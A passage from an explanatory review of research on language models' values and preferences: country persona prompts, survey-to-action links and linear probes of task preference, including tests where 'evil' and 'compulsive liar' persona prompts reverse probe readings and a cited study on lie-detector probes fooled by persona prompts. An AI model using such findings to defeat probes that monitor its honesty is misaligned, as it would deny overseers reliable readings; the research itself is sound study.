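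To find the cause, Wang ran 22 questions with and without the country's name, and with and without words labeling the ends of the scale. When the scale had only numbers, adding the name improved the ranking on ordinary scales and worsened it on reversed ones. When words labeled the ends, adding the name helped on every ordinary scale and on 8 of the 10 reversed scales in the main comparison. The model apparently had usable associations with the countries but misread the direction of the scale without the labels. Someone who saw only the results without labels could have concluded that the model had the countries' attitudes backwards.

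A second study, *Simulating Respondents, Not Single Questions* (2026), replaced one country with another in otherwise identical descriptions and compared the change in each of the model's average answers with the actual difference between the two countries. The correlation over 216 such comparisons was 0.655. Among effects above a small threshold, 72% went in the right direction, compared with about half expected from guessing.

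These results suggest that naming a country in the prompt can move survey values in a direction specific to that country, but the resulting answers may still be inaccurate. Wang found that Qwen shifted all 30 countries' averages upwards and made them too similar to one another. A forecast that averaged a country's neighbours ranked the countries about as well as Qwen did and came far closer to their actual levels, with a typical error of 0.056 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.180 for Qwen.

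The models also did not distinguish well between people in the same country. In the main experiment, the median correlation between the models' answers and individual answers within a country was at most 0.028. In the test with 22 questions, labeling the ends of the scale with words raised Qwen's correlation from 0.010 to 0.079, still well below the 0.210 that a regression on five demographic facts reached. Wang concludes that naming a country leads the models to an assumption about the whole country, which they do not revise when given further details about the person. The experiments cannot show whether that assumption comes from survey results or from stereotypes.

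Khan and colleagues were more critical of country prompts. On average, models' answers were 6.14 times as far from human answers as countries' answers were from one another. With prompts optimised on half of the questions and human answers, the ratio was still 1.94.

But their measure depends on the levels of the answers, which Wang also found to be poor, so it could miss a correct ordering of countries. It may also put the models at a disadvantage. A country's answer is presumably an average over its people and can fall between two options, whereas a model that always gives the same reply always matches one of them exactly. If a country's average is 0.5 on a four-point scale from 0 to 1, the nearest option is 0.17 away, which is already more than the standard deviation between countries.

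The wording of the cue also matters. *The Prompt Makes the Person(a)* (2025) compared ways of conveying a demographic group to five open models and found that using an interview format and names could reduce stereotyping and improve the match with human answers. *On the Alignment of Large Language Models with Global Human Opinion* reports that writing the prompt in a country's language can significantly improve the match with the opinions of people there. A model that barely responds to one sentence about Egypt may therefore respond more to one that is worded differently.

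### Prompts that state a value

When a prompt names a country, the model has to infer which values go with it. *Do LLMs Have Consistent Values?* (Rozen, Bezalel and colleagues, 2025) instead uses prompts that state a value. In its "Value Anchor" prompt, the model is told to answer as, for example, a person who is "obeying all rules and laws". The model then rates how similar it is to the people in 57 short descriptions, which together measure 19 values.

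Psychologists arrange these values in a circle. Neighbouring values, such as independence and a taste for novelty, tend to be important to the same people, while values on opposite sides, such as independence and conformity, tend to conflict. The value in the prompt received the highest score, as one would expect from a model that follows instructions. The scores for the other 18 are more informative, because the prompt gives no instructions about them. In five of the six models, these scores fell smoothly with distance around the circle from the value in the prompt.

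To compare this structure with human data, Rozen and colleagues drew a map that places values close together if their scores rise and fall together. They added up the squared distances between each value's position on the model's map and its position on the human map. The totals ranged from 0.42 to 0.92 with the plain questionnaire and from 0.10 to 0.23 with Value Anchors. Prompts that gave an age, gender, occupation and hobby usually matched the human map less closely than Value Anchors did, with totals between 0.15 and 0.75.

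An arbitrary disturbance of the kind Mukherjee and colleagues worried about probably wouldn't produce such an orderly pattern, but word association could. Texts about obeying rules often praise tradition too, and a model that had learned this would raise both scores without favouring either value.

### From survey values to actions

Shen and colleagues also tested whether a model's survey values predict how it rates actions. For each survey question, GPT-4-turbo wrote ten everyday situations and, for each situation, two actions that express opposite values. In one situation for the question about family, PersonX's spouse says that the couple's elderly parents should move in. The two actions are preparing a room and suggesting an assisted-living facility nearby.

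GPT-4 then checked that each situation was realistic, that the value was relevant to it and that the actions expressed the intended answers. Only situations that passed every check remained. For the published version, two other models reviewed 200 of these situations. Llama 3.1 70B agreed with nearly all of GPT-4's judgements, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet agreed with 90% to 99%, depending on the check.

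The model under test rated each action separately. Shen and colleagues added up the probabilities of the survey options at each end of the scale and correlated these totals with the ratings of the matching actions. Most correlations were between 0.2 and 0.4 in the published paper, compared with 0.1 to 0.3 in the preprint. Several smaller models showed no significant correlation or a negative one. Correcting for letter preferences helped a little. For the token readout of Qwen2.5 72B, it raised the correlation from 0.35 to 0.40. Even a correlation of 0.4 means that the survey values account for only 16% of the variation in the ratings.

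Some of this weakness may come from the scenarios. Someone who cares about family could still prefer the assisted-living facility because it offers better care or the parents want independence. People's answers to general questions may also predict such specific choices poorly, and the study has no human comparison to show how high a correlation to expect. The action test also left out the country personas, so it cannot show whether a persona that changes the survey value for family also changes the rating of the spare-room option. A change in both would be stronger evidence than a change in either alone.

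Survey values also transfer poorly to longer writing. In *Do Language Models Think Consistently?*, Nair and Wang (2026) inferred value preferences from five open models' short and long answers and found only a weak correlation between the two. Preferences inferred from long answers with different numbers of arguments agreed no better with each other. In these models, the inferred values depend heavily on the kind of answer the prompt requests, so multiple-choice questions alone may not explain the weak link between surveys and actions.

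## Preference probes when the prompt states likes and dislikes

Gilg and colleagues let a model choose between two tasks and carry out the one it picked. They avoided survey questions about values in the abstract, because the answers depend heavily on option letters, scales and wording. From thousands of the model's choices, they fitted the preference vector, a linear probe that scores a single task. They then put sentences such as "You adore cheese" before a task and checked whether the score changed along with the model's choices.

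They tested two open models, Gemma-3-27B and Qwen-3.5-122B. *Models have linear representations of what tasks they like* is an early report on the same project. It mainly covers Gemma and describes several of the tests in more detail.

### From choices to utilities

The method for fitting utilities comes from Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) in *Utility Engineering*. They wrote 500 short descriptions of possible events, such as receiving a ceramic coffee mug or receiving $5,000, and asked 23 models which of two events they would prefer. Each pair appeared in both orders so a habit of answering "A" would cancel out.

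A model may answer the same question differently on different occasions. Mazeika and colleagues therefore treat the utility of an option as a random draw from a normal distribution with mean μ and variance σ². The model picks A over B whenever its draw for A is the higher one, which gives

P(A over B) = Φ((μ_A − μ_B) / √(σ_A² + σ_B²))

Here Φ(z) is the probability that a draw from the standard normal distribution, with mean 0 and variance 1, falls below z. If the two variances add up to 1, the formula reduces to the one in the early report by Gilg's project:

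P(A over B) = Φ(μ_A − μ_B)

If two tasks have equal utilities, the model picks each with probability 50%. If task A's utility is 0.5 higher than task B's, the model picks A with probability Φ(0.5), or about 69%. A difference of 1 gives 84%, and a difference of 2 gives 98%.

Mazeika and colleagues found that a single set of utilities described the choices of larger models better than those of smaller ones. Cycles, in which a model prefers x to y, y to z and z to x, made up less than 1% of sampled triples in the largest models.

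Gilg and colleagues replaced the events with tasks from five public collections: real requests to ChatGPT, general instructions, competition mathematics, harmful requests, and prompts that put a model's principles under pressure. The model receives two tasks and must choose one by starting its reply with "Task A:" or "Task B:", then do it. In the early report, Gemma strongly favoured mathematics and fiction and avoided harmful requests.

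The 6,000 tasks in the later paper form almost 18 million pairs, far too many to ask about. An algorithm from Mazeika and colleagues selects pairs whose estimated utilities are close and which have had few comparisons so far. If one task's estimated utility is already 3 higher than another's, the formula predicts that the model will pick it 99.9% of the time, so asking the model to choose adds almost no information. *Models have linear representations of what tasks they like* needed only about 15 comparisons per task. Three repeats of the procedure with different random seeds produced utilities that correlated with the originals at 0.94.

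A stable ranking can still depend partly on the question's format. Khan and colleagues found that GPT-4o stopped ranking lives by country once "No preference" was an option, and the task prompt doesn't offer that option either. But here the model has to do the task it chooses, which ties the choice to some behaviour.

### Reading a utility from one task

To fit the probe, the researchers show the model one task at a time as an ordinary user message and record its activations at the end of that message. For Gemma they use the end-of-turn token, which closes the user's message. For Qwen they use the last token before the reply, where the probe did slightly better.

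Gemma's activations at one layer and token are a vector of 5,376 numbers, and the training set has 4,000 tasks. Because the probe has more weights than training examples, Gilg and colleagues needed the penalty of ridge regression. The penalty's exact strength made little difference, and the correlation on the validation tasks stayed between 0.862 and 0.870 as it varied over a roughly twentyfold range.

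The message contains only one task, so the score cannot come from comparing two tasks. The model has no options to name at that point, which answers a reader's concern about the early report that the probe might detect which option the model was about to name.

Mazeika and colleagues had already used linear probes on activations to predict the mean and variance of each event's utility. The predictions were near chance in Llama 3.2 1B, but in Llama 3.3 70B they explained the model's choices almost as well as the fitted utilities did. The researchers concluded that larger models contain representations of utility. Their experiment used one fixed set of preferences, so it could not show whether the probes' readings would change if the preferences did.

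The usual measure of a probe's accuracy is Pearson's correlation. For two quantities x and y, it is

r = average of (x − x̄)(y − ȳ) / (s_x s_y)

where x̄ and ȳ are the means and s_x and s_y the standard deviations. Adding a constant to every score, or multiplying every score by the same positive number, leaves r unchanged. On held-out tasks, the probe's scores correlated with the utilities at 0.867 for Gemma and 0.943 for Qwen. Squaring these figures gives the share of the variation in utility that the scores account for, 75% and 89%.

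*Models have linear representations of what tasks they like* reports that an earlier version of the Gemma probe correctly predicted 77% of the model's choices between two tasks. The maximum possible was about 87%, because the utilities do not fit the choices perfectly. The same procedure also worked on GPT-OSS-120B, with a correlation of 0.915.

A probe could do well on such a test just by recognising topics. If Gemma likes mathematics and avoids harmful requests, weights that detect those two topics will predict many of its preferences. Gilg and colleagues therefore divided the tasks into 14 topics, fitted the probe on 13 and tested it on the one left out. They repeated this for every topic and pooled the predictions. The correlation fell to 0.834 for Gemma and 0.872 for Qwen.

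The small drop shows that the probe has learned more than a list of topics and their popularity. It may still have learned broad descriptive features. When harmful requests are left out, the training set still contains requests about security, law and manipulating AI models. A feature such as "sounds illegal" would carry over from these to the missing topic.

As a check, they refitted the utilities and the Gemma probe five times, each time leaving out one of the five collections, and measured the cosine between the old and new directions, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for perpendicular ones. Without the collection of harmful requests, the cosine was 0.959, so the direction does not depend much on that collection. The cosine was lowest, at 0.705, without the general instructions.

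Probe accuracy also rises gradually through the network and peaks around the middle layers. Probes at Gemma's second layer already reached a correlation of about 0.6. Activations that early may reflect little more than the words in the message, as with the prompts about pain and pleasure.

Other directions besides the preference vector also predict utilities. When the researchers removed the preference vector from the activations and fitted a new probe to what was left, the new probe did almost as well on held-out tasks from familiar topics, but its accuracy fell sharply on unseen topics. They interpret the directions found after the removal as shortcuts specific to particular topics, and claim only that a direction with the right properties exists, not that it is unique.

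### How much the text alone predicts

The text-encoder baseline is a probe fitted to an encoder's output. If a task's content were enough to predict its utility, this baseline would do as well as the probe on Gemma's activations. The strength of this test depends on the encoder.

*Models have linear representations of what tasks they like* also fitted probes to all-MiniLM-L6-v2, an encoder with 22 million parameters, and to Gemma before its training as an assistant. All three probes predicted the utilities of the assistant version, and the table gives their correlations on unseen topics.

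| Source of the vectors | Correlation on unseen topics |
|---|---|
| Gemma-3-27B, assistant version | 0.82 |
| Gemma-3-27B, before assistant training | 0.63 |
| all-MiniLM-L6-v2 | 0.35 |

The report took the last figure, 0.35, to mean that a task's content explains some of the preference signal but not most of it. A reader objected that the encoder was too small to be a fair baseline. It might miss much of what a text says, and 0.35 would then understate how well a task's content can predict preferences. The reader proposed Qwen3-Embedding-8B, which is more than 300 times as large.

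The author agreed and tried the larger encoder, which performed almost as well as the version of Gemma without assistant training. This shrank the advantage of the assistant's activations over the text from 0.47 to about 0.2. The larger encoder could therefore extract from the text alone most of what had looked like the model's own contribution.

Gilg and colleagues adopted the larger encoder for the paper. The preference vector still does better than the baseline in both models, and its lead grows on unseen topics. In a separate test comparing harmful requests with harmless versions of them, however, the baseline separated the two better than the preference vector did at the end of the user's message.

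Even the remaining lead could have more than one explanation. Assistant training may have given Gemma preferences that its activations encode. But in a reply to the same reader, the early report's author suggested a more mundane explanation, that this training teaches a model to gather information about the whole message at the end of the user's turn. A probe there would then have a better summary of the task, and would predict the utilities better for that reason alone.

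The result for Gemma before assistant training is also ambiguous. At that stage the model has no settled character whose preferences a probe could find, yet its activations predicted the assistant's utilities fairly well. *Models have linear representations of what tasks they like* offers two explanations. The model may have learned to represent what the role it is playing would value, or it may have learned complicated descriptive features that only correlate with value, as "this action leads to food" would in an animal. Higher accuracy on a fixed set of preferences would not distinguish these explanations, so the tests that change the preferences matter more.

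### Stating a liking

The simplest of these tests uses eight subjects: cheese, cats, classical music, gardening, astronomy, cooking, ancient history and rainy weather. Each subject has six tasks written for the test and two prompts, one stating a liking for it and one stating a dislike, for a total of 16 prompts. None of the messages used to fit the probe stated a preference of this kind.

For each task, Gilg and colleagues calculate how much adding the prompt changes the probability that the model chooses the task, and how much it changes the probe's score. A task is "targeted" when the prompt concerns its subject, as with a task about cheese after "You adore cheese". On targeted tasks, they report a correlation of about 0.95 between the two changes. In the early report, the correlation over all tasks was 0.65.

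The correlation for targeted tasks rules out the simplest form of word association, which would have raised scores after "hate" as well and produced a correlation close to zero.

It does not rule out the possibility that the prompt's tone shifts the scores of all tasks, with friendly prompts raising them and hostile prompts lowering them. If only the targeted tasks were measured, this shift would look the same as a response to the stated like or dislike.

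The tasks outside the target help here. Let f be the share of targeted tasks. Suppose that targeted choices change by +0.4 or −0.4, that other choices do not change, and that every score changes by +1 or −1 according to tone. The average product of the two changes is 0.4f. Their standard deviations are 0.4√f and 1, so the correlation over all tasks is

r = 0.4f / (0.4√f) = √f

If the other tasks are the 42 written for the remaining subjects, f is 6/48 and tone alone would produce a correlation of 0.35. The reported 0.65 is well above that, so the probe probably responds to something about the subject, either alone or together with tone.

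### What two opposite groups do to a correlation

Half of the targeted tasks follow a prompt that states a liking and half follow one that states a dislike, so the data fall into two groups, one with positive changes and one with negative. The gap between the groups can produce a high correlation by itself. A correlation of 0.95 therefore does not necessarily mean that the probe tracks preferences closely, with the tasks that gained most in popularity also gaining most in score.

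The invented figures below show four cheese tasks under two prompts.

| Task | Change in choice, "adore" | Change in score, "adore" | Change in choice, "hate" | Change in score, "hate" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Essay | +0.5 | +0.5 | −0.5 | −0.5 |
| Quiz | +0.5 | +0.3 | −0.5 | −0.3 |
| Recipe | +0.3 | +0.5 | −0.3 | −0.5 |
| Joke | +0.3 | +0.3 | −0.3 | −0.3 |

After "You adore cheese", the changes in score and popularity both average +0.4, and each task's changes lie 0.1 above or below that, a variance of 0.01. The essay and the quiz gained equally in popularity, but their scores changed by different amounts, and the same is true of the recipe and the joke. The correlation across these tasks is therefore exactly zero, so the score change can't be used to predict which task gained most in popularity. The same holds after "You hate cheese".

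Now take all eight pairs of numbers together. Both overall means are zero, so the covariance is the average product of the two changes, which is 0.16. Each variance is 0.16 from the gap between the groups plus 0.01 from the scatter within them, or 0.17. The correlation is therefore

r = 0.16 / 0.17 ≈ 0.94

In this example, a probe that registered only "liked" or "disliked" would reach 0.94, and following every difference between the tasks perfectly would raise that only to 1. A reported value of 0.95 is therefore weak evidence about which of these the probe is closer to.

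Getting the sign right is still an achievement for a probe that was fitted without any such prompts. But utilities also vary in size, so a claim that the probe reads them needs evidence that it tracks size as well as sign. The direct check is to calculate the correlation separately for prompts that state likes and prompts that state dislikes. Gilg and colleagues do not report these correlations. Their plot of the two changes shows the targeted tasks in the expected quadrants, so the changes agree in direction.

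Probabilities are also an awkward scale for this check. If the model already chose a task 80% of the time, a stated liking can add at most 20 percentage points, however strong it is. Differences within a group would then partly reflect each task's starting probability. Utilities would work better because they have no upper limit.

The early report tests this once, by repeating all the pairwise choices under each prompt and fitting new utilities. These correlated with the default utilities at only 0.11, so the original ranking barely predicted the new one. The probe, applied to activations recorded under each prompt, predicted the new utilities with a correlation of 0.63 and picked the preferred task in a pair 66% of the time.

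These are the most informative numbers in the simple test, because both tasks in a pair follow the same prompt and any shift they share cancels out. The opposite groups also inflate this result less. If the pool was again the 48 purpose-written tasks, each prompt would target six of them, and 22% of pairs would contain one targeted task and one other. A probe that got all of those pairs right and performed at chance on the rest would reach 61%. The actual 66% is a little higher, which suggests some sensitivity to differences beyond the one the prompt names.

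The correlation of 0.11 is surprising, because a remark about cheese should barely affect whether a model would rather write about cats or astronomy. Perhaps the purpose-written tasks had similar utilities before the remark, so a small change was enough to reorder them. Or the prompts may have changed preferences among unrelated tasks, in which case the probe followed changes that the stated liking does not explain.

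### A maths problem about cheese

In the simple test, nothing in the task competes with the stated preference. The next test uses tasks that combine a subject with an unrelated type of work, such as a maths problem about cheese. Gemma tends to like mathematics, so for this problem the stated preference "You hate cheese" conflicts with an existing one.

In one version of the test, each prompt states a single attitude to one of eight subjects. In the other, each prompt expresses a liking for either a subject or a type of task and a dislike of the other, and a second prompt reverses the two attitudes. For example, one prompt expresses a passion for cheese and calls maths tedious, and its partner does the opposite. The 24 pairings of subject and task type give 48 prompts. A task counts as targeted if it involves the subject or the task type that the prompt mentions. The change in score correlated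 with the change in choice at 0.86 for single attitudes and 0.88 for opposing pairs.

The opposing pairs are the better design. Both prompts mention cheese and maths, so the mention alone would affect the scores equally. Each prompt also states one like and one dislike, which roughly balances the tone. To follow the model's choices, the probe's score has to depend on which of the two is liked and which is disliked. The score for a story about cheese should rise with the prompt that states a liking for cheese and fall with the one that states a dislike of it. The score for a maths problem that doesn't involve cheese should do the reverse.

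The objection about groups applies here as well. With group means of +0.4 and −0.4 and unrelated scatter inside each group, a within-group variance of 0.022 (a standard deviation of 0.15) would give 0.88. The changes could therefore vary quite widely within the groups without the probe predicting any of that variation.

Gilg and colleagues also refitted the utilities under these prompts. The default utilities predicted the new ones fairly well this time, since a model told to hate cheese may still choose maths problems as before. But the probe predicted them better, both in correlation and in the share of pairs it got right. A probe that reflected only the original preferences would do no better than the default utilities.

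### One sentence in a biography

In the last test, the researchers hide the preference among other information. The prompt is a ten-sentence biography of the character the model is to play, and its versions differ in only one sentence. That sentence gives the character a particular interest, gives it an unrelated interest, or expresses a dislike of the target. The researchers directly compare the version with the particular interest to the version with the dislike.

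*Models have linear representations of what tasks they like* reports 40 comparisons for Gemma, covering 20 target interests in each of two basic biographies. Each comparison ranked 50 tasks that had not been used to fit the probe, including one that matched the target interest. The matching task ranked first in 36 comparisons and second, behind a similar task, in the other four. Gilg and colleagues repeated the test on Qwen, where the matching task ranked first in 26 of 28 comparisons.

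By chance, a given task would come first once in 50 comparisons, so one would expect fewer than one success in 40. Ranking also avoids two problems with the simple test. A shift shared by all 50 tasks doesn't change their order, and a large gap between two groups can't inflate a rank. In the earlier formula's terms, this is a context-by-item effect. The effect is also precise, since one sentence out of ten affected the right task more than the other 49.

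Comparing the version that states an interest with the one that states a dislike makes the probe look somewhat better. According to the early report, comparing either version with the neutral biography captures only half of the change. Even under the neutral biography, Gemma already strongly preferred some of the target tasks, so stating an interest could add little.

The test also doesn't show whether the score reflects the strength of a stated preference. The matching task moved most, but a character with a mild interest in cheese might have produced the same ranking as one obsessed with it. A graded version would vary the sentence from "doesn't mind cheese" to "thinks of little else" and check whether the score and the frequency of choosing the matching task rise together.

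### Could a text encoder do the same?

In all these tests, the prompt names the subject and states the attitude outright. A probe could therefore pass them by registering only a description of the context, such as a favourable sentence about the task's subject.

The text-encoder baseline is the natural control for this. It would need to encode both the stated liking and the task, because an encoder that receives only the task gives the same vector whatever else the prompt says. Gilg and colleagues applied the baseline to prompts that describe a persona, and its scores changed under at least one of them, so a fixed encoder can be sensitive to context. They report no encoder scores for the stated likings, the maths problems about cheese or the biographies.

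The outcome is hard to predict. Encoders of this kind are mainly used to match texts by subject, and "You adore cheese" and "You hate cheese" have the same subject. If their vectors are nearly identical, the baseline will fail the biography test, and the preference vector's success will be partly due to Gemma's own processing. But the early report had already underestimated what an encoder could do when it relied on a model with 22 million parameters. If the larger encoder also ranked the matching task first in, say, 30 of 40 biographies, the probe's score of 36 would be much less impressive.

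Gilg and colleagues could run this control with their existing prompts and encoder. Computing separate correlations for likes and dislikes would take even less work, since it requires no new measurements.

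## Personas that change or reverse preferences

Telling a model to play a character can change its preferences among almost all tasks, whereas telling it that it adores cheese changes them mainly among a handful. Gilg and colleagues wrote persona prompts for several characters. The most extreme is Damien Kross, who enjoys cruelty for its own sake and finds constructive work disgusting. If Gemma takes on his tastes, it should prefer requests that it normally avoids.

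Kross is a harder test than the cheese prompts because the preference vector is derived from choices that are all the opposite of what Kross would choose. A probe that had only learned to give harmful content a low score, because the default Assistant avoids it, would still do so when the model plays Kross. Nothing comparable would have kept the score for cheese from rising.

Personas that reverse preferences also help researchers detect a probe that doesn't respond to the persona. If a character's utilities correlate with the Assistant's at 0.8, a probe that still tracks the Assistant's preferences would predict the character's utilities quite well, and a researcher might wrongly conclude that it responds to the persona. If the correlation is −0.5, the same probe will tend to rank the character's tasks in reverse.

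### Harmful tasks and their harmless twins

Gilg and colleagues took 500 harmful requests from BailBench, one of the collections in their task pool, and had a language model rewrite each one as a harmless request on the same topic. They then prefilled the assistant's replies instead of letting the model write its own, giving each harmful request a harmful answer and each harmless version a harmless answer. They applied the probe at the marker that closes the reply, subtracted the harmless version's score from the harmful one's, and averaged the differences. The subtraction cancels any shift that all scores share.

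They ran the same conversations, persona prompt included, through the text-encoder baseline. These are the average differences for Gemma:

| Readout | Assistant | Evil persona | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preference vector | −4.52 | +1.15 | +5.67 |
| Text-encoder baseline | −3.23 | −1.01 | +2.22 |

Under the Assistant persona, both readouts score the harmless twin higher. Under the evil persona, the preference vector scores the harmful twin higher, while the encoder still scores the harmless one higher, but the margin is about a third of what it was.

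The change of sign matters because simpler effects could explain a gap that only shrinks. The persona prompt adds the same long passage to both conversations, which makes them more alike, so an encoder that represents each conversation as a single vector will probably place them closer together. A passage about cruelty also makes the harmless conversation look less harmless. Either effect would move the gap towards zero, but neither explains why it would change sign. To score the harmful reply higher, a readout has to combine the persona with the content of the reply.

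Even so, the encoder moved in the same direction as the preference vector, so text alone may explain part of the 5.67 shift. If text moved both readouts by the same amount, it would account for 2.22 of the shift, or 39%. If it shrank both gaps by the same proportion, it would have moved the preference vector's gap from −4.52 to −1.41, or 55% of the shift. Under either assumption, text would not explain much of the shift, including the gap's change from negative to positive.

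Both probes were fitted on the Assistant's utilities, without any data from the evil persona, so worse information about preferences can't explain the encoder's failure to reverse. Since the baseline may be partly evaluative, Gilg and colleagues distinguish the two readouts by how far each moves with the persona.

The vector could still be descriptive if Gemma represents whether a reply is in character, and does so better than the encoder. Probes meant to detect lies have had a similar problem with prefilled answers. In *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026) placed true and false answers after the same persona prompt, such as a flat-earther's, and found that many existing probes tracked how likely the answer was or whether it followed instructions, rather than whether it was true.

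Compliance could still explain the reversal, because a harmful reply obeys the Kross prompt better than a harmless one does. How likely the model was to write each reply is a less convincing explanation. In a separate test of open-ended requests, Gemma with the Kross prompt and no steering carried out none of the harmful ones, so it may have been unlikely to write the prefilled harmful answers even in character.

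### Where the sign does not change

Gilg and colleagues measured the harm gap at two positions in both Gemma and Qwen, and it reversed only in Gemma, at the end of the prefilled reply. It narrowed without reversing in Qwen at that position and in both models at the end of the user's message.

The failure at the end of the user's message is a problem for the claim that the vector follows preferences, because the researchers fitted Gemma's probe at that position and no prefilled answer can affect the reading there. Qwen's probe predicted the Assistant's utilities more accurately than Gemma's did but still failed to respond to the persona, so a good fit to the Assistant does not guarantee such a response.

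Perhaps the model had only partly taken on the character. Gemma declined the role when asked under the Kross prompt what makes a meaningful life, and described itself as a harmless AI assistant. If some of the Assistant's reluctance remains under the prompt, a gap that stays slightly below zero could be accurate. Fitting utilities to these 500 pairs under the Kross prompt would show whether the gap should be positive or negative.

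The researchers used a persona called Aura as a control. Its prompt describes an AI with subjective experience and its own projects, which likes philosophical reflection and dislikes rote formatting. Nothing in the prompt favours harm. Aura narrowed the harm gap in both models and at both positions but never reversed it. A long persona prompt therefore weakens the distinction between harmful and harmless tasks whatever the character is like, but reversing the distinction takes something more specific.

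Aura's prompt contains no cruel language, though, so it cannot show whether the model has to adopt Kross's tastes or only read about them. A closer control would keep the full description of Kross but present him as a character in someone else's story. If the vector reflects the model's own choices, the harm gap should stay negative under that prompt.

### Lying and partisan characters

Gilg and colleagues fitted the preference vector only to choices between tasks, but it also separates true statements from false ones. They tested it on about 500 true and 500 false commonsense claims that both models judged correctly all three times. In one version of the test, the user asks the model to say the claim. In the other, the claim appears as a prefilled answer to a question.

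They report the separation as Cohen's *d*, the difference between the two groups' average scores divided by the typical spread within a group:

d = (mean score of true claims − mean score of false claims) / standard deviation within groups

The separation between true and false claims (*d*) was about 1.9 for Gemma and 1.27 for Qwen. If the scores in each group follow a normal distribution, a *d* of 1.9 means that a randomly chosen true claim scores higher than a randomly chosen false one about 91% of the time.

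When the prompt told Gemma that it was a compulsive liar disgusted by accuracy, *d* at the end of the user's message went from +1.9 to −1.84. The evil persona had failed to reverse the harm gap at this position. The sign of *d* also changed at the end of the prefilled answer. Aura reduced the separation but kept its sign. In Qwen, the lying prompts had smaller effects.

A liar prefers to say false things, so a readout of preferences should reverse when the model is prompted to lie. The text-encoder baseline also reversed under these prompts, so they add little evidence that the preference vector measures more than text. They do strengthen the harm result, because they show that the baseline's readout can change sign with the prompt, and it did not do so under the evil persona.

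The model may still represent what is true when the vector reverses. Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026), in *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, prompted Llama 3.3 70B to play historical figures such as Darwin and applied probes fitted to separate true statements from false ones. The model readily took on the characters and asserted beliefs of their period that are now known to be wrong, but the probes' readings barely changed. One possible explanation for both results is that the model's representation of what is true stays fairly stable, while the preference vector reflects whether saying it suits the character. The comparison is loose, because the two studies used different models and Darwin, unlike a liar, would have believed what he said.

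For politics, Gilg and colleagues turned survey questions into first-person statements of opinion, prefilled them as answers, and compared a progressive Democrat persona with a conservative Republican one. The two models' results were the opposite of those for harm. Qwen's scores changed sign with the party, while Gemma's separated the two sides strongly under the Democrat prompt and hardly at all under the Republican one. Which preferences reverse therefore depends on the model as well as the persona. The reversal of the harm gap in Gemma is the clearest case that the encoder does not match.

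### One probe, seven characters

These tests compare two kinds of item at a time. Gilg and colleagues also fitted utilities for Gemma under six persona prompts and for the Assistant, to see whether the preference vector follows a character's tastes across the whole range of tasks. They had first tried fifteen prompts on 500 tasks, grouped the characters by their choices, and kept one from each group. The six characters are Kross, Aura, a mathematician, a strategist who wants influence, a contrarian who avoids the obvious choice, and a slacker who avoids effort. No two of the seven sets of utilities correlate above 0.51.

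The transfer test applied the Assistant's probe to activations from held-out tasks preceded by a persona prompt. It then correlated the probe's scores with utilities fitted to the choices the model made as that persona.

The baseline is the correlation between each character's utilities and the Assistant's, which is the score a probe would get if it reproduced the Assistant's preferences exactly, whatever the prompt. For Kross, the baseline is −0.146, but the Assistant's probe predicted Kross's utilities with a correlation of +0.243. The probe also did better than the baseline for the other five characters.

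The scores account for only 6% of the variation in Kross's utilities, and a correlation of −0.146 means that his tastes are mostly unrelated to the Assistant's, although the two have opposite preferences about harm. In an earlier experiment by the same group, a sadist persona reversed the model's preferences more thoroughly and preferred harmful requests to all other tasks. The predictions of the Assistant's probe correlated with that persona's utilities at −0.16.

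The baseline is also less strict than it looks. Gilg and colleagues treat it as a ceiling for a probe that predicts only what the Assistant would prefer, but real probes make errors, and those errors could happen to agree with the character. Let r_a be the correlation between a fixed set of scores and the Assistant's utilities, and r_u the correlation between the Assistant's utilities and the character's. The scores can then correlate with the character's utilities at up to

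r_a r_u + √((1 − r_a²)(1 − r_u²))

With r_a = 0.867, the probe's accuracy for the Assistant, and r_u = −0.146, the limit is 0.37, so scores that did not depend on the persona could in principle reach 0.243. But the part of the scores unrelated to the Assistant's utilities would then have to correlate with Kross's utilities at about 0.74, which would be a remarkable coincidence. If that part were also unrelated to Kross's utilities, the correlation would be −0.13.

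So the scores probably changed with the persona in Kross's case. The argument is weaker for milder characters. If r_u is 0.4, the limit rises to 0.80, and a fixed probe could beat the baseline just by failing to capture some of the Assistant's peculiarities. A better baseline would be the correlation between the character's utilities and the probe's scores for the same tasks without the persona prompt.

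Gilg and colleagues repeated the test by fitting a probe on each of the seven characters and testing it on the other six. All 42 pairs beat the baseline. The average correlation was about 0.44, and it was similar from the middle of the network to the late layers.

A probe's accuracy on its own character was a poor guide to how well it transferred to others. The contrarian's probe transferred best, although it predicted its own character's utilities least accurately. The slacker's probe predicted its own character best but transferred worst. Perhaps the slacker's choices depend mostly on how long a task will take, which is easy to detect but matters less to the other characters. Transfer also depended on direction. Between Kross and the mathematician, the correlation was 0.45 higher in one direction than in the other.

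The weights of the seven probes are far from parallel, with an average cosine of 0.09 between pairs, but the model could still share representations across characters. Many activations are correlated, so two probes can weight different activations and still produce similar scores. How well a probe predicts another character's utilities is therefore better evidence of sharing than the angle between the weights.

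### What the probe retains from the character it was fitted to

When the slacker's probe is applied to the mathematician's activations, the scores may reflect the mathematician's tastes, leftover tastes of the slacker, or both. To separate these influences, Gilg and colleagues calculated partial correlations across the 30 combinations that do not involve the Assistant. A partial correlation measures how closely two quantities are related after removing what a third predicts about each, in this case the utilities of the character in the prompt. The scores' remaining correlation was 0.672 with the utilities of the character whose probe was used and 0.293 with the Assistant's.

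Without that removal, a probe's scores correlated at 0.674 with the utilities of the character it was trained on, but only at 0.43 with those of the character in the prompt. The scores therefore respond only partly to the persona in the prompt, and on average they match the original character's preferences better.

The 0.293 figure is relevant to a different idea, that a single agent lies behind all the characters a model plays. If that agent had the Assistant's preferences, they should affect every probe's scores. The researchers removed the influence of both characters in each combination, then compared what remained of the scores with the utilities of each other character. The mathematician's utilities matched best, and the Assistant's came second, about level with Aura's and the strategist's. The researchers found no sign that scores shift towards the Assistant's preferences in particular.

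Training one probe on several characters reduced the problem. With the training set held at 2,000 tasks, the probe's average correlation with a held-out character's utilities rose from 0.49 with one training character to 0.71 with four, or from 24% to 50% of the variation explained. Features that matter to only one character presumably lose weight when the probe has to predict the choices of several. Gemma's activations therefore contain more preference information common to these characters than the probe trained on the Assistant picks up.

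An earlier abstract by Gilg and colleagues, still on the website of the machine-learning conference ICML, calls the preference representation "largely shared across personas". The abstract of the October 2026 version says only that "some preference information transfers" across the prompted personas tested. The later wording fits the results better, because the average correlation of 0.43 leaves four-fifths of the variation unexplained and the scores lean towards the character used in fitting.

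### Characters trained into the weights

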